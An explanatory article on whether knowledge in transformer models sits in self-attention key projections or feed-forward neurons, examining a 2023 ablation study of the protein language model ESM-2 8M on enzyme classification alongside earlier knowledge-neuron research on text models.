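# Whether the key projections of transformer self-attention hold concentrated knowledge, and how neuron ablation tests it

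## Self-attention, the feed-forward block and the two meanings of "key"

A transformer is a neural network that turns each element of a sequence, such as a word in a sentence, into a list of numbers and then updates those lists over a stack of layers. Nearly all large language models are transformers, as are most protein language models, which learn from amino-acid sequences instead of text. Both kinds of model can complete facts or patterns from their training data, and researchers have tried for years to find which layers, which parts of a layer, and perhaps even which neurons hold that knowledge.

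A 2023 study of enzymes proposes that knowledge is concentrated in the part of the layer that computes attention's "key" vectors. Older work places it in the feed-forward block, which also contains something researchers call keys. A third view holds that single neurons are the wrong place to look. The shared vocabulary makes these positions easy to confuse, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of how the layer is built.

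### Proteins as text

A protein is a chain of amino acids. Biologists write it as a string of letters, with a different letter for each of the 20 standard amino acids. A protein language model treats each letter as a token, the unit it reads. *Toward the Explainability of Protein Language Models for Sequence Design* (Hunklinger and Ferruz, 2025) defines such a model as a network that estimates the probability of an amino-acid sequence, and so learns statistical patterns that help predict structure and function.

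ESM-2, a family of protein language models from Meta, is trained by masked prediction, which means predicting the original amino acids at selected positions in a sequence. According to *Synthesizing Proteins on the Graphics Card* (2024), training selects about 15 per cent of positions, then masks some, replaces some with a different amino acid and leaves the rest unchanged. Hugging Face's *ESM-2* model card gives an example using the 76 amino acids of the protein ubiquitin, with the twenty-first masked. The model has to predict the missing one, aspartic acid, from the other 75.

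The model could often use a motif, a short pattern of amino acids that recurs across many proteins, usually because it serves a function. For instance, many enzymes that split molecules with water contain a glycine, any amino acid, a serine, any amino acid and another glycine, in that order. The serine carries out the reaction, so evolution has preserved it and its neighbours while much of the rest of the sequence changed. Other regularities span more of the protein. A domain, such as a zinc finger, is a larger unit that folds and functions as a whole, and amino acids far apart in the chain can sit side by side in the folded protein.

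Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions, and they are classified by the kind of reaction. Oxidoreductases move electrons, transferases move chemical groups from one molecule to another, and hydrolases split bonds with water. Lyases break bonds by other means, isomerases rearrange a molecule, and ligases join two molecules together. These six classes are based on chemistry rather than ancestry or sequence, so two hydrolases may share no motif. A model that sorts enzymes into classes from sequence alone therefore has to recognise many different patterns for each class.

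### One layer, step by step

The ESM-2 models range from 8 million to 15 billion parameters, and the enzyme study used the smallest. That model has six layers, and between layers it represents each token by a hidden state of 320 numbers. Each layer applies self-attention, which moves information between tokens, and then a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this design.

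Take a token with hidden state $x$, written as a row of $d$ numbers. Self-attention multiplies it by three learned weight matrices to get three new vectors:

$$q = xW_Q, \qquad k = xW_K, \qquad v = xW_V$$

These are the token's query, key and value. The three multiplications (plus a constant, the bias, which the formulas here omit) are the query, key and value projections. Roughly speaking, the query encodes what information is relevant to this token, the key encodes what other tokens' queries are matched against, and the value encodes the information passed to those tokens when they match.

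To update token $i$, the network compares its query with the key of every token $t$ in the sequence, including its own. The comparison is a dot product: multiply the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and add up the results. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

$$a_{it} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_t / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{s} \exp(q_i \cdot k_s / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

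Here $d_k$ is the number of coordinates in a key. Vaswani and colleagues divide by its square root because dot products tend to be larger for vectors with more coordinates, and very large scores push softmax into a region where training barely changes the weights. Three tokens with scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0 would get about 67, 24 and 9 per cent of the attention. Scores of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same split, since only the differences between scores matter. One token's share can rise only if the share going to others falls.

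The output for token $i$ is the weighted sum of all tokens' values, $\sum_t a_{it} v_t$. Queries and keys affect this output only by determining the weights $a_{it}$.

A layer does all this several times in parallel, in units called heads. Each head has its own slice of the three projections and therefore its own attention pattern. The layer joins the heads' outputs end to end, multiplies the result by a fourth matrix $W_O$, and adds it to the incoming hidden state. Because of this addition, called the residual connection, each part of a layer adjusts the hidden state rather than replacing it.

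Each layer of ESM-2 8M has 20 heads, and each head has queries and keys of 16 coordinates ($20 \times 16 = 320$). Jedryszek and Crook (2026) report these figures in *Retrieval and competition*, an analysis that followed individual heads through the model. The enzyme study, *Identification of Knowledge Neurons in Protein Language Models* (Nori, Singireddy and Ten Have, 2023), gives the number of heads as six, which is the number of layers.

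Nothing described so far depends on the order of the words or amino acids. ESM-2 adds this information with rotary position embeddings. After the projections and before the dot product, each head splits the 16 coordinates of every query and key into eight pairs, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. Because the query and key both rotate, their dot product depends on how far apart the two tokens are, not on their absolute positions. The eight pairs rotate at different speeds, with the fastest completing a full turn about every six tokens and the slowest taking nearly 20,000. The rotation does not change the length of any pair, and it is not applied to values.

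Then comes the feed-forward block, which consists of two linear layers with a simple non-linear function $f$ between them. In the notation of Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, again without biases:

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = f(xK^{\top})\,V$$

The first matrix expands the hidden state into hidden neurons, typically four times as many as the hidden state has coordinates. The function $f$ then acts on each neuron separately. In the original transformer, $f$ set negative numbers to zero; ESM-2 uses GELU, a smoothed version of that function. The second matrix brings the result back to the original width, and the layer adds it to the hidden state.

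### Two things called a key

The letters $K$ and $V$ in that last formula are where the trouble starts. Write the block out one hidden neuron at a time and it becomes

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

where $k_i$ is the $i$-th row of $K$ and $v_i$ the $i$-th row of $V$. Hidden neuron $i$ compares the hidden state with $k_i$, and the better the match, the more of $v_i$ it adds to the output. This looks a good deal like attention, with the hidden state in the role of the query. It looks even more like an earlier design called a neural memory, which stores pairs of keys and values and looks them up with a softmax. Geva and colleagues point out that the missing softmax is the only difference, and they read the feed-forward block as a memory on that basis. Their $k_i$ are keys in a perfectly reasonable sense. They are not the keys of self-attention, and "memory key" is a safer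 name for them.

| | Key vector in self-attention | Memory key in the feed-forward block |
|---|---|---|
| What it is | The key projection's output for one token | The input weights of one hidden neuron |
| When it changes | With every new sequence | Only with further training |
| How many in one layer of ESM-2 8M | 20 per token, one for each head | 1,280, whatever the sequence |
| Coordinates | 16 | 320 |
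| What the network compares it with | Queries from every token in the sequence | The hidden state of the token at hand |
| What happens next | Softmax across tokens, then a mix of their values | GELU on each match separately, then a sum of fixed value vectors |

For ubiquitin, the input to ESM-2 8M is 78 tokens (the 76 amino acids plus a start and an end marker), and each layer computes 1,560 key vectors. The model replaces these vectors when it processes the next protein, while the 1,280 memory keys keep their trained values.

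The term "feed-forward network" is also ambiguous. In the broad sense, it covers any network whose signals run from input to output without looping back, including a single linear layer. Vaswani and colleagues even use the term within attention, for an older variant that scores each query and key with a small network instead of a dot product. Nori and colleagues are therefore correct in the broad sense when they call the query, key and value projections "feed-forward networks". But they also credit the idea that knowledge sits in those projections to *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021), whose hypothesis concerned the two-layer feed-forward block. That paper does set the block's formula beside that of self-attention and label the block's two linear layers "key" and "value", which may explain the confusion.

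Self-attention and the feed-forward block both compare a hidden state with learned weights. Each column of $W_K$ is a fixed vector, and the projection multiplies the hidden state by it much as the feed-forward block multiplies the hidden state by a memory key. The two differ in how they use the result. Each hidden neuron in the feed-forward block has its own value vector, so a neuron that responds to a motif can add information about that motif directly to the hidden state. A coordinate of an attention key has no such vector and instead contributes one product to a sum of 16. That sum becomes a score, which helps determine how much of some token's value gets through.

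A finding about either kind of key therefore needs support from experiments on that kind. Showing that memory keys match recognisable patterns provides evidence about the feed-forward block, but doesn't establish whether the key projection contains anything similar. If damaging the key projection ruins a model's predictions, the damaged part may have held knowledge of motifs, or it may only have directed attention to tokens whose useful content the model computed elsewhere.

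### Counting neurons

"Neuron" also has several meanings. Hunklinger and Ferruz define it as a computational unit within a component of a model, which is broad enough to cover every use in this literature. In the projections, a neuron is one output coordinate, and no non-linear function follows it. A key neuron, for example, is one of the 320 numbers that the key projection produces for a token, before the rotary step. Query and value neurons are the equivalent coordinates in their own projections. In the feed-forward block, a neuron is one hidden unit between the two linear layers, together with its memory key and its value vector. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) search ESM-2 8M for known biological concepts and use "neuron" to mean one of the 320 coordinates of the hidden state.

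The width of the feed-forward block in ESM-2 8M is harder to find in print than the rest. Hugging Face's *PlantPLM-8M* model card, which describes a version of the model with further training on plant proteins, gives 1,280. That fits the usual fourfold expansion, and a configuration file on Hugging Face for the next size up shows the same ratio (480 to 1,920). The counts follow by multiplication:

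| Part of ESM-2 8M | Neurons per layer | Neurons in six layers | Weights in six layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query projection | 320 | 1,920 | 614,400 |
| Key projection | 320 | 1,920 | 614,400 |
| Value projection | 320 | 1,920 | 614,400 |
| Feed-forward block | 1,280 | 7,680 | 4,915,200 |

The fourth attention matrix, $W_O$, adds 614,400 weights, bringing the total for the six layers to about 7.4 million. This is close to the 7.5 million parameters that the plant model's card lists for the whole network ("8M" is rounded). The feed-forward blocks hold two-thirds of the weights in the layers, as Geva and colleagues report for transformers generally, and the key projections hold a twelfth. Searching for knowledge only among query, key and value neurons therefore leaves out most of each layer's weights.

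### Taking neurons out

Ablation is the standard way to test whether a neuron matters. It means replacing the neuron's activation or weights with zero, an average, or the value from another input, and then measuring what the model loses. In a linear layer, setting all of an output neuron's weights and its bias to zero is equivalent to setting its activation to zero, because the neuron then outputs zero for every input. The same method works on larger components, such as a whole attention head.

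A removal test ablates the selected neurons and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. If performance collapses, it depended on those neurons. If it does not, either they contributed nothing to the task or other parts of the model can compensate for their loss.

A preservation test instead keeps the selected neurons and ablates the others of the same kind. If the resulting submodel still performs well, the selected neurons are sufficient as long as the rest of the network runs normally. For instance, a preservation test on query, key and value neurons leaves the feed-forward blocks intact.

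The two tests can give very different results for the same component, as Jedryszek and Crook found in ESM-2 8M. Proteins typically begin with the amino acid methionine, and the model predicts methionine when the first position is masked, often even for proteins that start with something else. When the researchers removed one head in the sixth layer, the model stopped predicting methionine in about 65 per cent of their test sequences. When they kept that head as the only working one at the masked position, the model predicted methionine in 5 per cent. Keeping one head from the first layer as well raised the figure to 100 per cent, because the early head helps to build the query that the later one uses.

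The result also depended on which positions in the sequence they ablated. When they zeroed whole components at the masked position alone, only the loss of layer six's attention part caused widespread failure. When they zeroed components at every position, the feed-forward blocks of layers one, two and four were usually necessary too. Those blocks shape the key and value vectors that the head in layer six reads at the start marker, and ablating only the masked position had left them running there.

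## The case that key projections hold concentrated knowledge

Nori, Singireddy and Ten Have studied the same small model as Jedryszek and Crook, but ablated individual neurons in the query, key and value projections rather than whole attention heads. They then measured how well the model could still sort enzymes into classes. In December 2023 they reported that the neurons most worth keeping were concentrated in the key projections, and suggested that these neurons capture knowledge of enzyme motifs.

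They call such neurons knowledge neurons, a term from research on text models, and define them as components that express understanding of important information. This definition is loose enough that a neuron might qualify because it stores a fact, detects a pattern, or helps route information stored elsewhere in the model. The experiment only ranks neurons by their importance to one task, and the claim about knowledge is a later explanation of that ranking.

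### Fine-tuning and selection

As released, ESM-2 8M predicts missing amino acids and has no output for enzyme classes, so Nori and colleagues fine-tuned it by continuing its training on enzyme sequences labelled with one of the six classes. They used 11,731 sequences from the Protein Data Bank, an archive of protein structures, training on 80 per cent and holding back the other 2,346 or so for testing. The full fine-tuned model reached an accuracy of 0.9131, which would be roughly 200 mistakes on the test set.

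They then chose which query, key and value neurons to preserve, using two scoring methods and a random baseline. The simpler method, mean activation, averages each neuron's output over many sequences and keeps the neurons with the highest averages. This takes little compute, but the score doesn't depend on whether the model gets the answer right. A neuron with a large output for every protein would score well even if it didn't help distinguish a hydrolase from a ligase.

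Integrated gradients does take the answer into account. *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts* (2024) describes the version that Dai and colleagues applied to feed-forward neurons in BERT, a text model trained by masked prediction. Hold one neuron at zero, raise it gradually to its normal value $\bar{w}$, and at each step measure how sensitive the probability $P$ of the correct answer is to a small further change. The score adds up those sensitivities:

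$$\mathrm{Attr}(w) = \bar{w}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{w})}{\partial w}\, d\alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ runs from 0, where the neuron outputs zero, to 1, where it has its normal value. For enzyme classification, the natural choice of $P$ is the probability of the correct class. The same formula works for a weight, with the trained weight in place of $\bar{w}$.

The method goes step by step because a gradient measured only at the normal value can miss an important neuron. Suppose the probability of the right class climbs from 0.3 to 0.9 as a neuron rises from zero to half its normal value, then stays flat. The gradient at the normal value is zero, which suggests that the neuron has no effect, but the integral is 0.6. When only one neuron changes, as here, the integral equals the probability with the neuron working minus the probability with it set to zero. The score therefore predicts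 how much the probability would fall if that neuron alone were removed, but not necessarily the effect of removing thousands of neurons at once.

Nori and colleagues removed thousands of neurons at once in preservation tests that kept 50, 25, 10 or 1 per cent of them. The three projections have a total of 5,760 output coordinates across six layers, so keeping 1 per cent would leave about 58, an average of fewer than ten per layer.

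The random baseline keeps the same number of neurons but ignores their scores. It is needed because a network can often lose many neurons without much harm, so the selected neurons could perform well even if their scores were uninformative. Both scoring methods consistently outperformed the baseline, so the submodel's accuracy depends on which neurons it keeps as well as how many. How far the accuracies can support a claim about stored knowledge is a separate question.

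### Which neurons survived

The claim about keys comes from heatmaps, whose colours show where in the model the preserved neurons are. As the share of preserved neurons shrank, value neurons dropped out first, then query neurons, and key neurons lasted longest. Nori and colleagues describe this as a "high density of knowledge neurons in the key vector prediction networks", their name for the key projections.

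The query, key and value projections have the same width, so a random selection would draw about a third of its neurons from each, whatever share of neurons is preserved. A selection made up mostly of key neurons therefore can't be explained by the key projections being larger. However, feed-forward neurons were not candidates for selection, so the ranking only compares the key projections with the query and value projections.

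The value neurons were eliminated first, which is a little surprising because only values carry content into the layer's output. If knowledge sat in what the layer passes on, we would expect value neurons to survive longest.

### Three reasons why it might be the keys

Nori and colleagues offer three explanations for the pattern. They are separate arguments, and each needs some unpacking.

If some key neurons make queries match much better with the tokens that matter to the classification, attention will be more selective and will draw more of its output from those tokens. Removing those neurons will make attention less selective, so they should score as important in ablation tests.

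This explains how a key neuron could matter without storing anything about enzymes, but it explains less well why keys outlasted queries. The attention score is the dot product of the query and the key, so, leaving the rotary step aside, zeroing a coordinate of the query removes the same term as zeroing the matching coordinate of the key. Something else must therefore account for the difference.

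The second argument, about specialisation, has two premises: key vectors represent different features of the input sequence, and motifs are among the features that help to identify an enzyme's class. If individual key neurons specialise in individual features, then the neurons that matter most for classification may each capture a particular motif. Nori and colleagues present this conclusion as a possibility, writing that the neurons "could" capture such knowledge.

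An invented motif shows how this might work. Suppose that many hydrolases contained a tryptophan, a lysine, any amino acid and then a histidine, and that enzymes in the other classes did not. A histidine by itself would be weak evidence of an enzyme's class, since histidines occur in every class, but a histidine at the end of this motif would be strong evidence that the enzyme was a hydrolase.

Now suppose that the layers before the third have added information about neighbouring amino acids to each token's hidden state. The motif's histidine then has a different hidden state from other histidines. One column of $W_K$ happens to align with that difference, so the corresponding key neuron outputs 4 at the motif's histidine and 0 at every other token. The start marker, which in this example collects information about the whole protein for the classifier, has a query with a 4 in the same coordinate.

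The two numbers multiply to 16. Dividing by the square root of the key's 16 coordinates leaves 4, which is what the neuron adds to the histidine's score. In a sequence of 100 tokens that otherwise score equally, the histidine would have received 1 per cent of the start marker's attention. With the extra 4, it receives

$$\frac{e^4}{e^4 + 99} \approx 0.36$$

More than a third of what this head passes to the start marker now comes from one amino acid, the histidine. Zeroing the key neuron brings that share back down to 1 per cent. If the histidine's value vector carries information that favours "hydrolase", losing this one neuron out of 5,760 could make the model predict the wrong class.

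The example ignores the rotary step, but it can still hold because the slowest pairs of coordinates barely rotate over the length of a protein.

One difficulty is that the key projection processes one token at a time, so it can't detect that a histidine follows a tryptophan and a lysine unless an earlier layer has already written that into the histidine's hidden state. In the first layer, the hidden state depends only on the amino acid, so any given key neuron produces the same output for every histidine in every protein. It could pick out histidines but not motifs. In later layers, a key neuron might respond to a motif quite reliably, but earlier layers would have done much of the recognition, and the value would carry the information that the motif is associated with hydrolases. Whether the key neuron then stores the model's knowledge of the motif is partly a matter of definition.

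One premise is that protein models learn motifs. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) write that these models are thought to capture common motifs, but that the specifics of their features are not well understood. They trained sparse autoencoders on ESM-2 and found a mixture of generic features and features specific to particular protein families. Those features came from the hidden state that runs between layers, so they aren't direct evidence of whether key neurons specialise.

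The third argument is that keys compress the input. Each head's key is a short vector that has to represent everything about a token that might matter for matching. If training packs that information tightly, each coordinate carries a lot of it, and few can be removed without harming the model. A large share of the neurons in the key projections should then be important.

In ESM-2 8M, each head does compress the hidden state into a shorter key, but its queries and values are just as short. Together, the heads in a layer also produce as many key coordinates as the hidden state has. The argument therefore holds only if training packs more useful information into keys than into values. Otherwise, value neurons should be as hard to remove as key neurons, but they were removed first.

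The three arguments also differ in what they imply about stored knowledge. The first could be true even if no key neuron encoded anything recognisable. The third requires keys to be rich in information, but that information could be spread over many coordinates. Only the second implies that individual key neurons correspond to particular subjects, and it is the one the paper's abstract highlights.

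### What the authors claim, and what remains unclear

The firm part of the claim is that two selection methods beat random choice and that both point to the key projections. Nori and colleagues did not identify what any neuron encodes. They write that the specific knowledge each neuron learns remains difficult to interpret, and they leave characterising it to future work.

They also suggest that knowing which components matter for classifying enzymes could help researchers adapt the model's architecture to that task and obtain better numerical representations of enzymes. Generative models that design small-molecule drugs could then use those representations to propose enzyme inhibitors with a higher success rate. These uses don't depend on the motif hypothesis, because a model can be trimmed successfully without anyone knowing what the remaining neurons do.

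They also caution that human experts should verify the model's predictions. They advise particular care in applying the results to disordered proteins, which lack a fixed fold, because the Protein Data Bank mostly represents proteins with healthy function. They mistakenly describe ESM itself as trained on a subset of that archive, but Meta trained ESM-2 on UniRef, a far larger collection of protein sequences. The caution about disordered proteins still applies to the fine-tuning.

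The paper's main text and a figure caption disagree about which selection method picks which neurons, which makes the result harder to interpret. The disagreement doesn't affect the general finding about keys, because Nori and colleagues report it for both methods, but it leaves unclear how the two methods differ.

The other concerns what the paper counts as a neuron. Each cell of the heatmaps stands for 200 "neurons", but each projection in ESM-2 8M has 320 outputs, and 200 does not go into 320. Perhaps the last cell is smaller than the others. Another possibility is that the heatmaps count weights. One projection in one layer has $320 \times 320 = 102{,}400$ of them, which makes exactly 512 cells of 200. That is only a guess from the arithmetic, but the two readings describe very different submodels:

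| Share preserved | Number kept, if a neuron is an output coordinate | Number kept, if a "neuron" is a single weight |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 2,880 | 921,600 |
| 25 per cent | 1,440 | 460,800 |
| 10 per cent | 576 | 184,320 |
| 1 per cent | 58 | 18,432 |

On the first reading, the smallest submodel has 58 working neurons and the rest are silent. On the second, the 18,432 surviving weights could be spread over all 5,760 neurons, leaving each with about three of its original 320. Perhaps no neuron would then be intact, and "key neurons survive" would mean that many individual connections into the key projections survive. The difference matters most for the motif hypothesis. In the invented example, the key neuron recognised the motif's histidine by combining many coordinates of the hidden state, and it might not be able to do so with only three weights.

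### Later work

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the experiment, or a follow-up that works out what any of the surviving key neurons responds to. Later papers sometimes cite the experiment for more than it established. *ProtSAE* (Liu, Lei and colleagues) cites it among early work that identified neurons associated with certain biological concepts, but the experiment linked neurons only to success at a six-way classification. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) cites it as an example of integrated gradients, in a passage about knowledge neurons in the feed-forward block. A reader who followed only that citation might well assume that the enzyme study found its neurons there too.

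The closest thing to a follow-up is an attempt to label neurons automatically. In *Automated Neuron Labelling Enables Generative Steering and Interpretability in Protein Language Models*, Banerjee, Martinez and colleagues (2025) ran 500,000 proteins through ESM-2 models, including the 8M version, and recorded activations at every linear layer, including the key projections. For each neuron, a language model proposed short descriptions based on the proteins that activated the neuron most. One such description was a preference for flagellins, the proteins that form bacterial flagella. A second model then predicted the neuron's activation from each description, and the most predictive description became the label.

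This partly provides the characterisation that Nori and colleagues left for later, but it doesn't test their hypothesis. Banerjee and colleagues recorded how strongly each whole protein activated a neuron, so their labels describe types of protein. A neuron that responded to four amino acids in a flagellin would get much the same label as one that responded to the flagellin's overall composition. Banerjee and colleagues also don't single out neurons in the key projections. The sample labels they print give a neuron's layer and index, but not which of that layer's linear layers it belongs to.

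They did intervene on the neurons, but by turning them up rather than off. In the 8M model they multiplied the activations of selected neurons by 200 and added 10, then had the model generate sequences. Properties such as molecular weight moved in the direction of the labels, while randomly chosen neurons produced no such steady shift. This is evidence that the labelled neurons can influence the model's output when driven very hard, but weaker evidence of what they do at normal strength. The method also worked poorly for motifs. Of 100 sequences steered towards a zinc finger, one contained a fully correct pattern. They list pruning neurons according to their labels, which would be closer to the enzyme experiment, as future work.

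Hinjos and Urcelay (2026), in *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*, searched ESM-2 8M for single units that could pick out the amino acids covered by each of 110 biological annotations. They scored each unit by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen amino acid with the annotation above one without it, where 0.5 is chance. The best feed-forward neurons averaged 0.877 on held-out proteins, compared with 0.833 for the best coordinates of the hidden state. Testing the motif hypothesis requires this kind of check on whether one unit responds at the right places within a protein, but the search did not include key neurons.

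Ablation studies of the model have not isolated the key projections either. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) describes a preliminary experiment on sparse-autoencoder features at layer four, in which weakening one feature changed the model's predictions of which amino acids touch in the folded protein. Jedryszek and Crook silenced heads by zeroing each head's output just before the output projection. This removes the joint effect of the head's queries, keys and values, so it can show that the model needs the head, but not which of the three it needs or whether the head depends mostly on a few coordinates of the key vectors.

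## The case that feed-forward neurons hold the knowledge

Nori and colleagues searched only the query, key and value projections, but most research on where language models store knowledge has focused on the feed-forward block. The case for that block started from its formula. Researchers then studied what individual hidden neurons respond to, and later switched those neurons off or rewrote them to see what the model lost.

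Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues compared the feed-forward block to a key-value memory in 2019. In *Augmenting Self-Attention with Persistent Memory*, they moved the block's parameters into self-attention as permanent memory cells. The design worked, but Geva and colleagues point out that its success is little evidence of what the block does in an ordinary transformer, and they set out to find what it stores there.

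### Patterns in, predictions out

The hypothesis is that a hidden neuron's memory key detects a pattern in the text so far, and its value vector raises the probability of words that tend to follow that pattern. For instance, a memory key might respond to phrases that describe a period of time and end in "a", and the matching value vector might favour "while".

Geva and colleagues tested the first half on a 16-layer language model with 4,096 hidden neurons per layer, trained on Wikipedia articles. They sampled ten neurons per layer, or 160 out of 65,536. They ran the training sentences through the model one prefix at a time ("I", "I love", "I love dogs") and collected the 25 prefixes that activated each sampled neuron most.

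Graduate students in language processing looked for patterns that appeared in at least three of these 25 prefixes. They labelled a pattern shallow if it concerned wording, such as a shared last word, and semantic if it concerned a topic.

Every neuron studied had at least one identifiable pattern, and the average was 3.6. Between 65 and 80 per cent of the prefixes fitted at least one of their neuron's patterns. A neuron in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", whether the sentence was about art or football. One in the last layer responded to sentences about television shows, even when the sentences had few words in common. Shallow patterns dominated layers one to nine, and semantic patterns became more common from layer ten.

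A second experiment supported this split. The researchers deleted one token at a time from the texts that most strongly activated each of 1,600 neurons. Deleting the last token changed the activation more than deleting the first, which makes sense if many neurons respond to how a text ends. Deleting the last token had less effect in the upper layers.

However, the study's threshold for a pattern was fairly low. Three matches among a neuron's top 25 prefixes were enough, so the other 22 may be unrelated to the pattern, and only one person annotated each neuron. The study also had no comparison set, such as the top prefixes for random directions in the hidden state. And it covered only each neuron's strongest responses. On a typical input, 10 to 50 per cent of a layer's neurons are active, so the average neuron must be active on a similar share of inputs, and its top 25 prefixes are a tiny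 and unusual sample of those.

The evidence for the second half of the hypothesis is weaker. Geva and colleagues multiplied each value vector by the matrix that turns the model's final hidden state into word probabilities, then checked whether the highest-scoring word was the one that followed the prefix that most strongly activated the neuron. The two words almost never matched in layers one to ten. From layer 11 the match rate climbed to 3.5 per cent, compared with 0.0004 per cent for a random guess.

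That rate is far above chance but still low, and it was higher for neurons with confident predictions. Of the 100 value vectors that put the most probability on a single word, nearly all were in layers 11 to 16, and 46 correctly predicted the next word for at least one of their neuron's top 50 prefixes. One neuron in layer 15 predicted "part", which was the right next word for 92 per cent of its top prefixes, including one ending in "owing in large".

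Geva and colleagues suggest a possible explanation but leave it open. The lower layers may represent words differently from the output, in which case this method would fail to read their value vectors even if the vectors were informative.

### Hundreds of neurons at a time

The same study found that a typical input activates between 400 and 2,000 neurons in a layer, and the block adds up all of their value vectors. In at least 68 per cent of cases, in every layer, the top-ranked word for the sum was not the top-ranked word for any single neuron. These findings are good reasons not to think of the block as a database with one entry per neuron, as the examples might suggest.

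In 60 per cent of the cases where the summed output predicted the same word as at least one neuron, that word was very common, such as "the" or "of". In 43 per cent of them, the prefix was shorter than five tokens. Geva and colleagues suggest that the model may store very common patterns in single neurons and combine many neurons for everything else.

The block's output is also only one contribution to the hidden state. Adding this output usually left the model's top prediction unchanged. When the prediction changed, it rarely became the word that the block's output ranked highest. More often it became a third word, a compromise between the block's output and the existing hidden state.

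Nori and colleagues' motif hypothesis is similar to the first half of this one, but it concerns key neurons and protein motifs instead of hidden neurons and phrases. Researchers have examined what the hidden neurons respond to, at least in text, but not what the key neurons respond to. Geva and colleagues expected their findings to hold for other transformers, including models trained by masked prediction, but left testing this to later work.

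### A handful of neurons per fact

Dai and colleagues searched BERT for the neurons behind individual facts. The model's 12 layers have 3,072 hidden neurons each, or 36,864 in total.

Dai and colleagues started with facts that consist of a subject, a relation and an answer, such as Azerbaijan, capital and Baku. A cloze prompt states the fact with the answer missing, as in "The capital of Azerbaijan is ___". The prompts came from ParaRel, a dataset in which experts had written several templates for each relation, such as "[X] is produced by [Y]" and "[Y] and its product [X]" for one of them. Dai and colleagues kept the 34 relations that had at least four templates.

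For each prompt, they used integrated gradients to score every hidden neuron at the masked position, approximating the integral with a 20-step sum. They kept the neurons that scored above a set fraction of the prompt's highest score.

Dai and colleagues then kept only the neurons that passed the threshold for a large enough share of the fact's paraphrases. Some neurons score well because they respond to the grammar of the prompt or to a particular word in it. Varying the wording should filter these out and leave the neurons that express the fact.

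In the version of the paper published in 2022, an average of 4.13 neurons per fact survived. The researchers then set those neurons to zero, or doubled their activation, and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. For comparison, they did the same with neurons chosen by how active they were:

| How the neurons were chosen | Change when set to zero | Change when doubled |
|---|---|---|
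| Integrated gradients, filtered across paraphrases | −29.03 per cent | +31.17 per cent |
| Activation | −1.47 per cent | −1.27 per cent |

A few neurons out of nearly 37,000 have a sizeable effect on a fact's probability, and the most active neurons are mostly not among them. An earlier version of the paper reported larger effects from more neurons: 5.99 per fact, with the fact's probability falling by 37.03 per cent and rising by 46.42 per cent. The probability of unrelated facts fell by only 0.39 and 0.15 per cent in that version. The number of neurons per fact depends on the thresholds, so "about four" doesn't measure how many neurons a fact occupies.

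A fall of 29 per cent also does not mean that the fact is gone. If the figure is a relative change, as the wording suggests, an answer with a probability of 0.60 would fall to about 0.43 and might well still be BERT's first choice. The removal test shows that the selected neurons help BERT recall the fact, but it does not show where the rest of the probability comes from.

Duplication may be part of the answer. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) reports that distinct sets of neurons can store the same fact, and calls them degenerate knowledge neurons, after a similar phenomenon in biology. If so, a model that lost one set could still answer using another, and a removal test would underestimate the importance of both. The paper limited its search to pairs of neurons to keep it tractable.

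### Do the neurons belong to the fact?

A neuron that affects a model's recall of a fact might respond to something broader than that fact. To check, Dai and colleagues collected new sentences with a search engine. In the earlier version of the paper, the fact's neurons had an average activation of 0.451 on sentences that contained both the subject and the answer, 0.020 on sentences with only the subject, and −0.018 on random sentences.

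Sentences that mentioned both names didn't always activate the neurons strongly. For Azerbaijan's capital, the sentences with the strongest activation stated that Baku was the capital, while one of the weakest gave the time of sunrise in Baku. This is some evidence that the neurons hold the fact, but the wording is a confounder. The strong sentences tend to contain the word "capital" and the weak ones don't, so a neuron that responded to that word in a suitable context would produce the same ranking.

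The printed examples also include a neuron that is not exclusive to one fact. Neuron 1,122 in layer ten is listed for both Azerbaijan's capital and the birthplace of the composer Kurt Schwertsik, which is Vienna, so it may have something to do with cities. Critics have since argued that such neurons store token patterns rather than facts, and a 2026 replication interprets them as routing neurons.

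Dai and colleagues also tried to change facts by editing the weights. To replace an old answer with a new one, they took the value vector of each selected neuron, subtracted the old answer's word embedding $t$ (the vector that represents the word) and added eight times the new one's, $t'$:

$$v_i \leftarrow v_i - t + 8t'$$

In the earlier version, this edit changed BERT's prediction in 48.5 per cent of cases and made the new answer the top prediction in 34.4 per cent. The same edit to random neurons changed 4.7 per cent of predictions and never produced the new answer.

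The random control is weaker than it looks. A neuron's activation scales its value vector's contribution to the output, so editing the value vector of a neuron that is close to zero on the prompt has almost no effect. Knowledge neurons are active on these prompts by design, but random neurons may not be. A fairer comparison would edit other neurons that were just as active, and it might show a much smaller gap.

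Erasing a whole relation partly worked. The researchers took the 20 neurons that appeared most often among the facts of one relation and set their value vectors to zero. They then measured perplexity, which rises as the model gives less probability to the correct words. For people's birthplaces, it roughly doubled, from 1,450 to 2,996, but for citizenship it rose by only 37 per cent. Perplexity on other relations rose by 1 to 10 per cent.

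In the abstract of the earlier version, Dai and colleagues described the neurons' activation as "highly correlated" with the expression of the corresponding facts. In the abstract published in 2022, they wrote "positively correlated" and described the studies as preliminary.

### What the enzyme study took from this work

Nori and colleagues present their experiment as following this line of research, although Dai and colleagues searched only the feed-forward block and assigned self-attention a different role, passing information between tokens.

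Nori and colleagues also report that Dai and colleagues showed a network "consisting of just the knowledge neurons" outperforming a random subset of the same size. That would be a preservation test, but Dai and colleagues' paper on BERT doesn't contain one. They suppressed, amplified and edited the neurons they had selected, and always left the others running. They used random neurons only as the control for updating facts.

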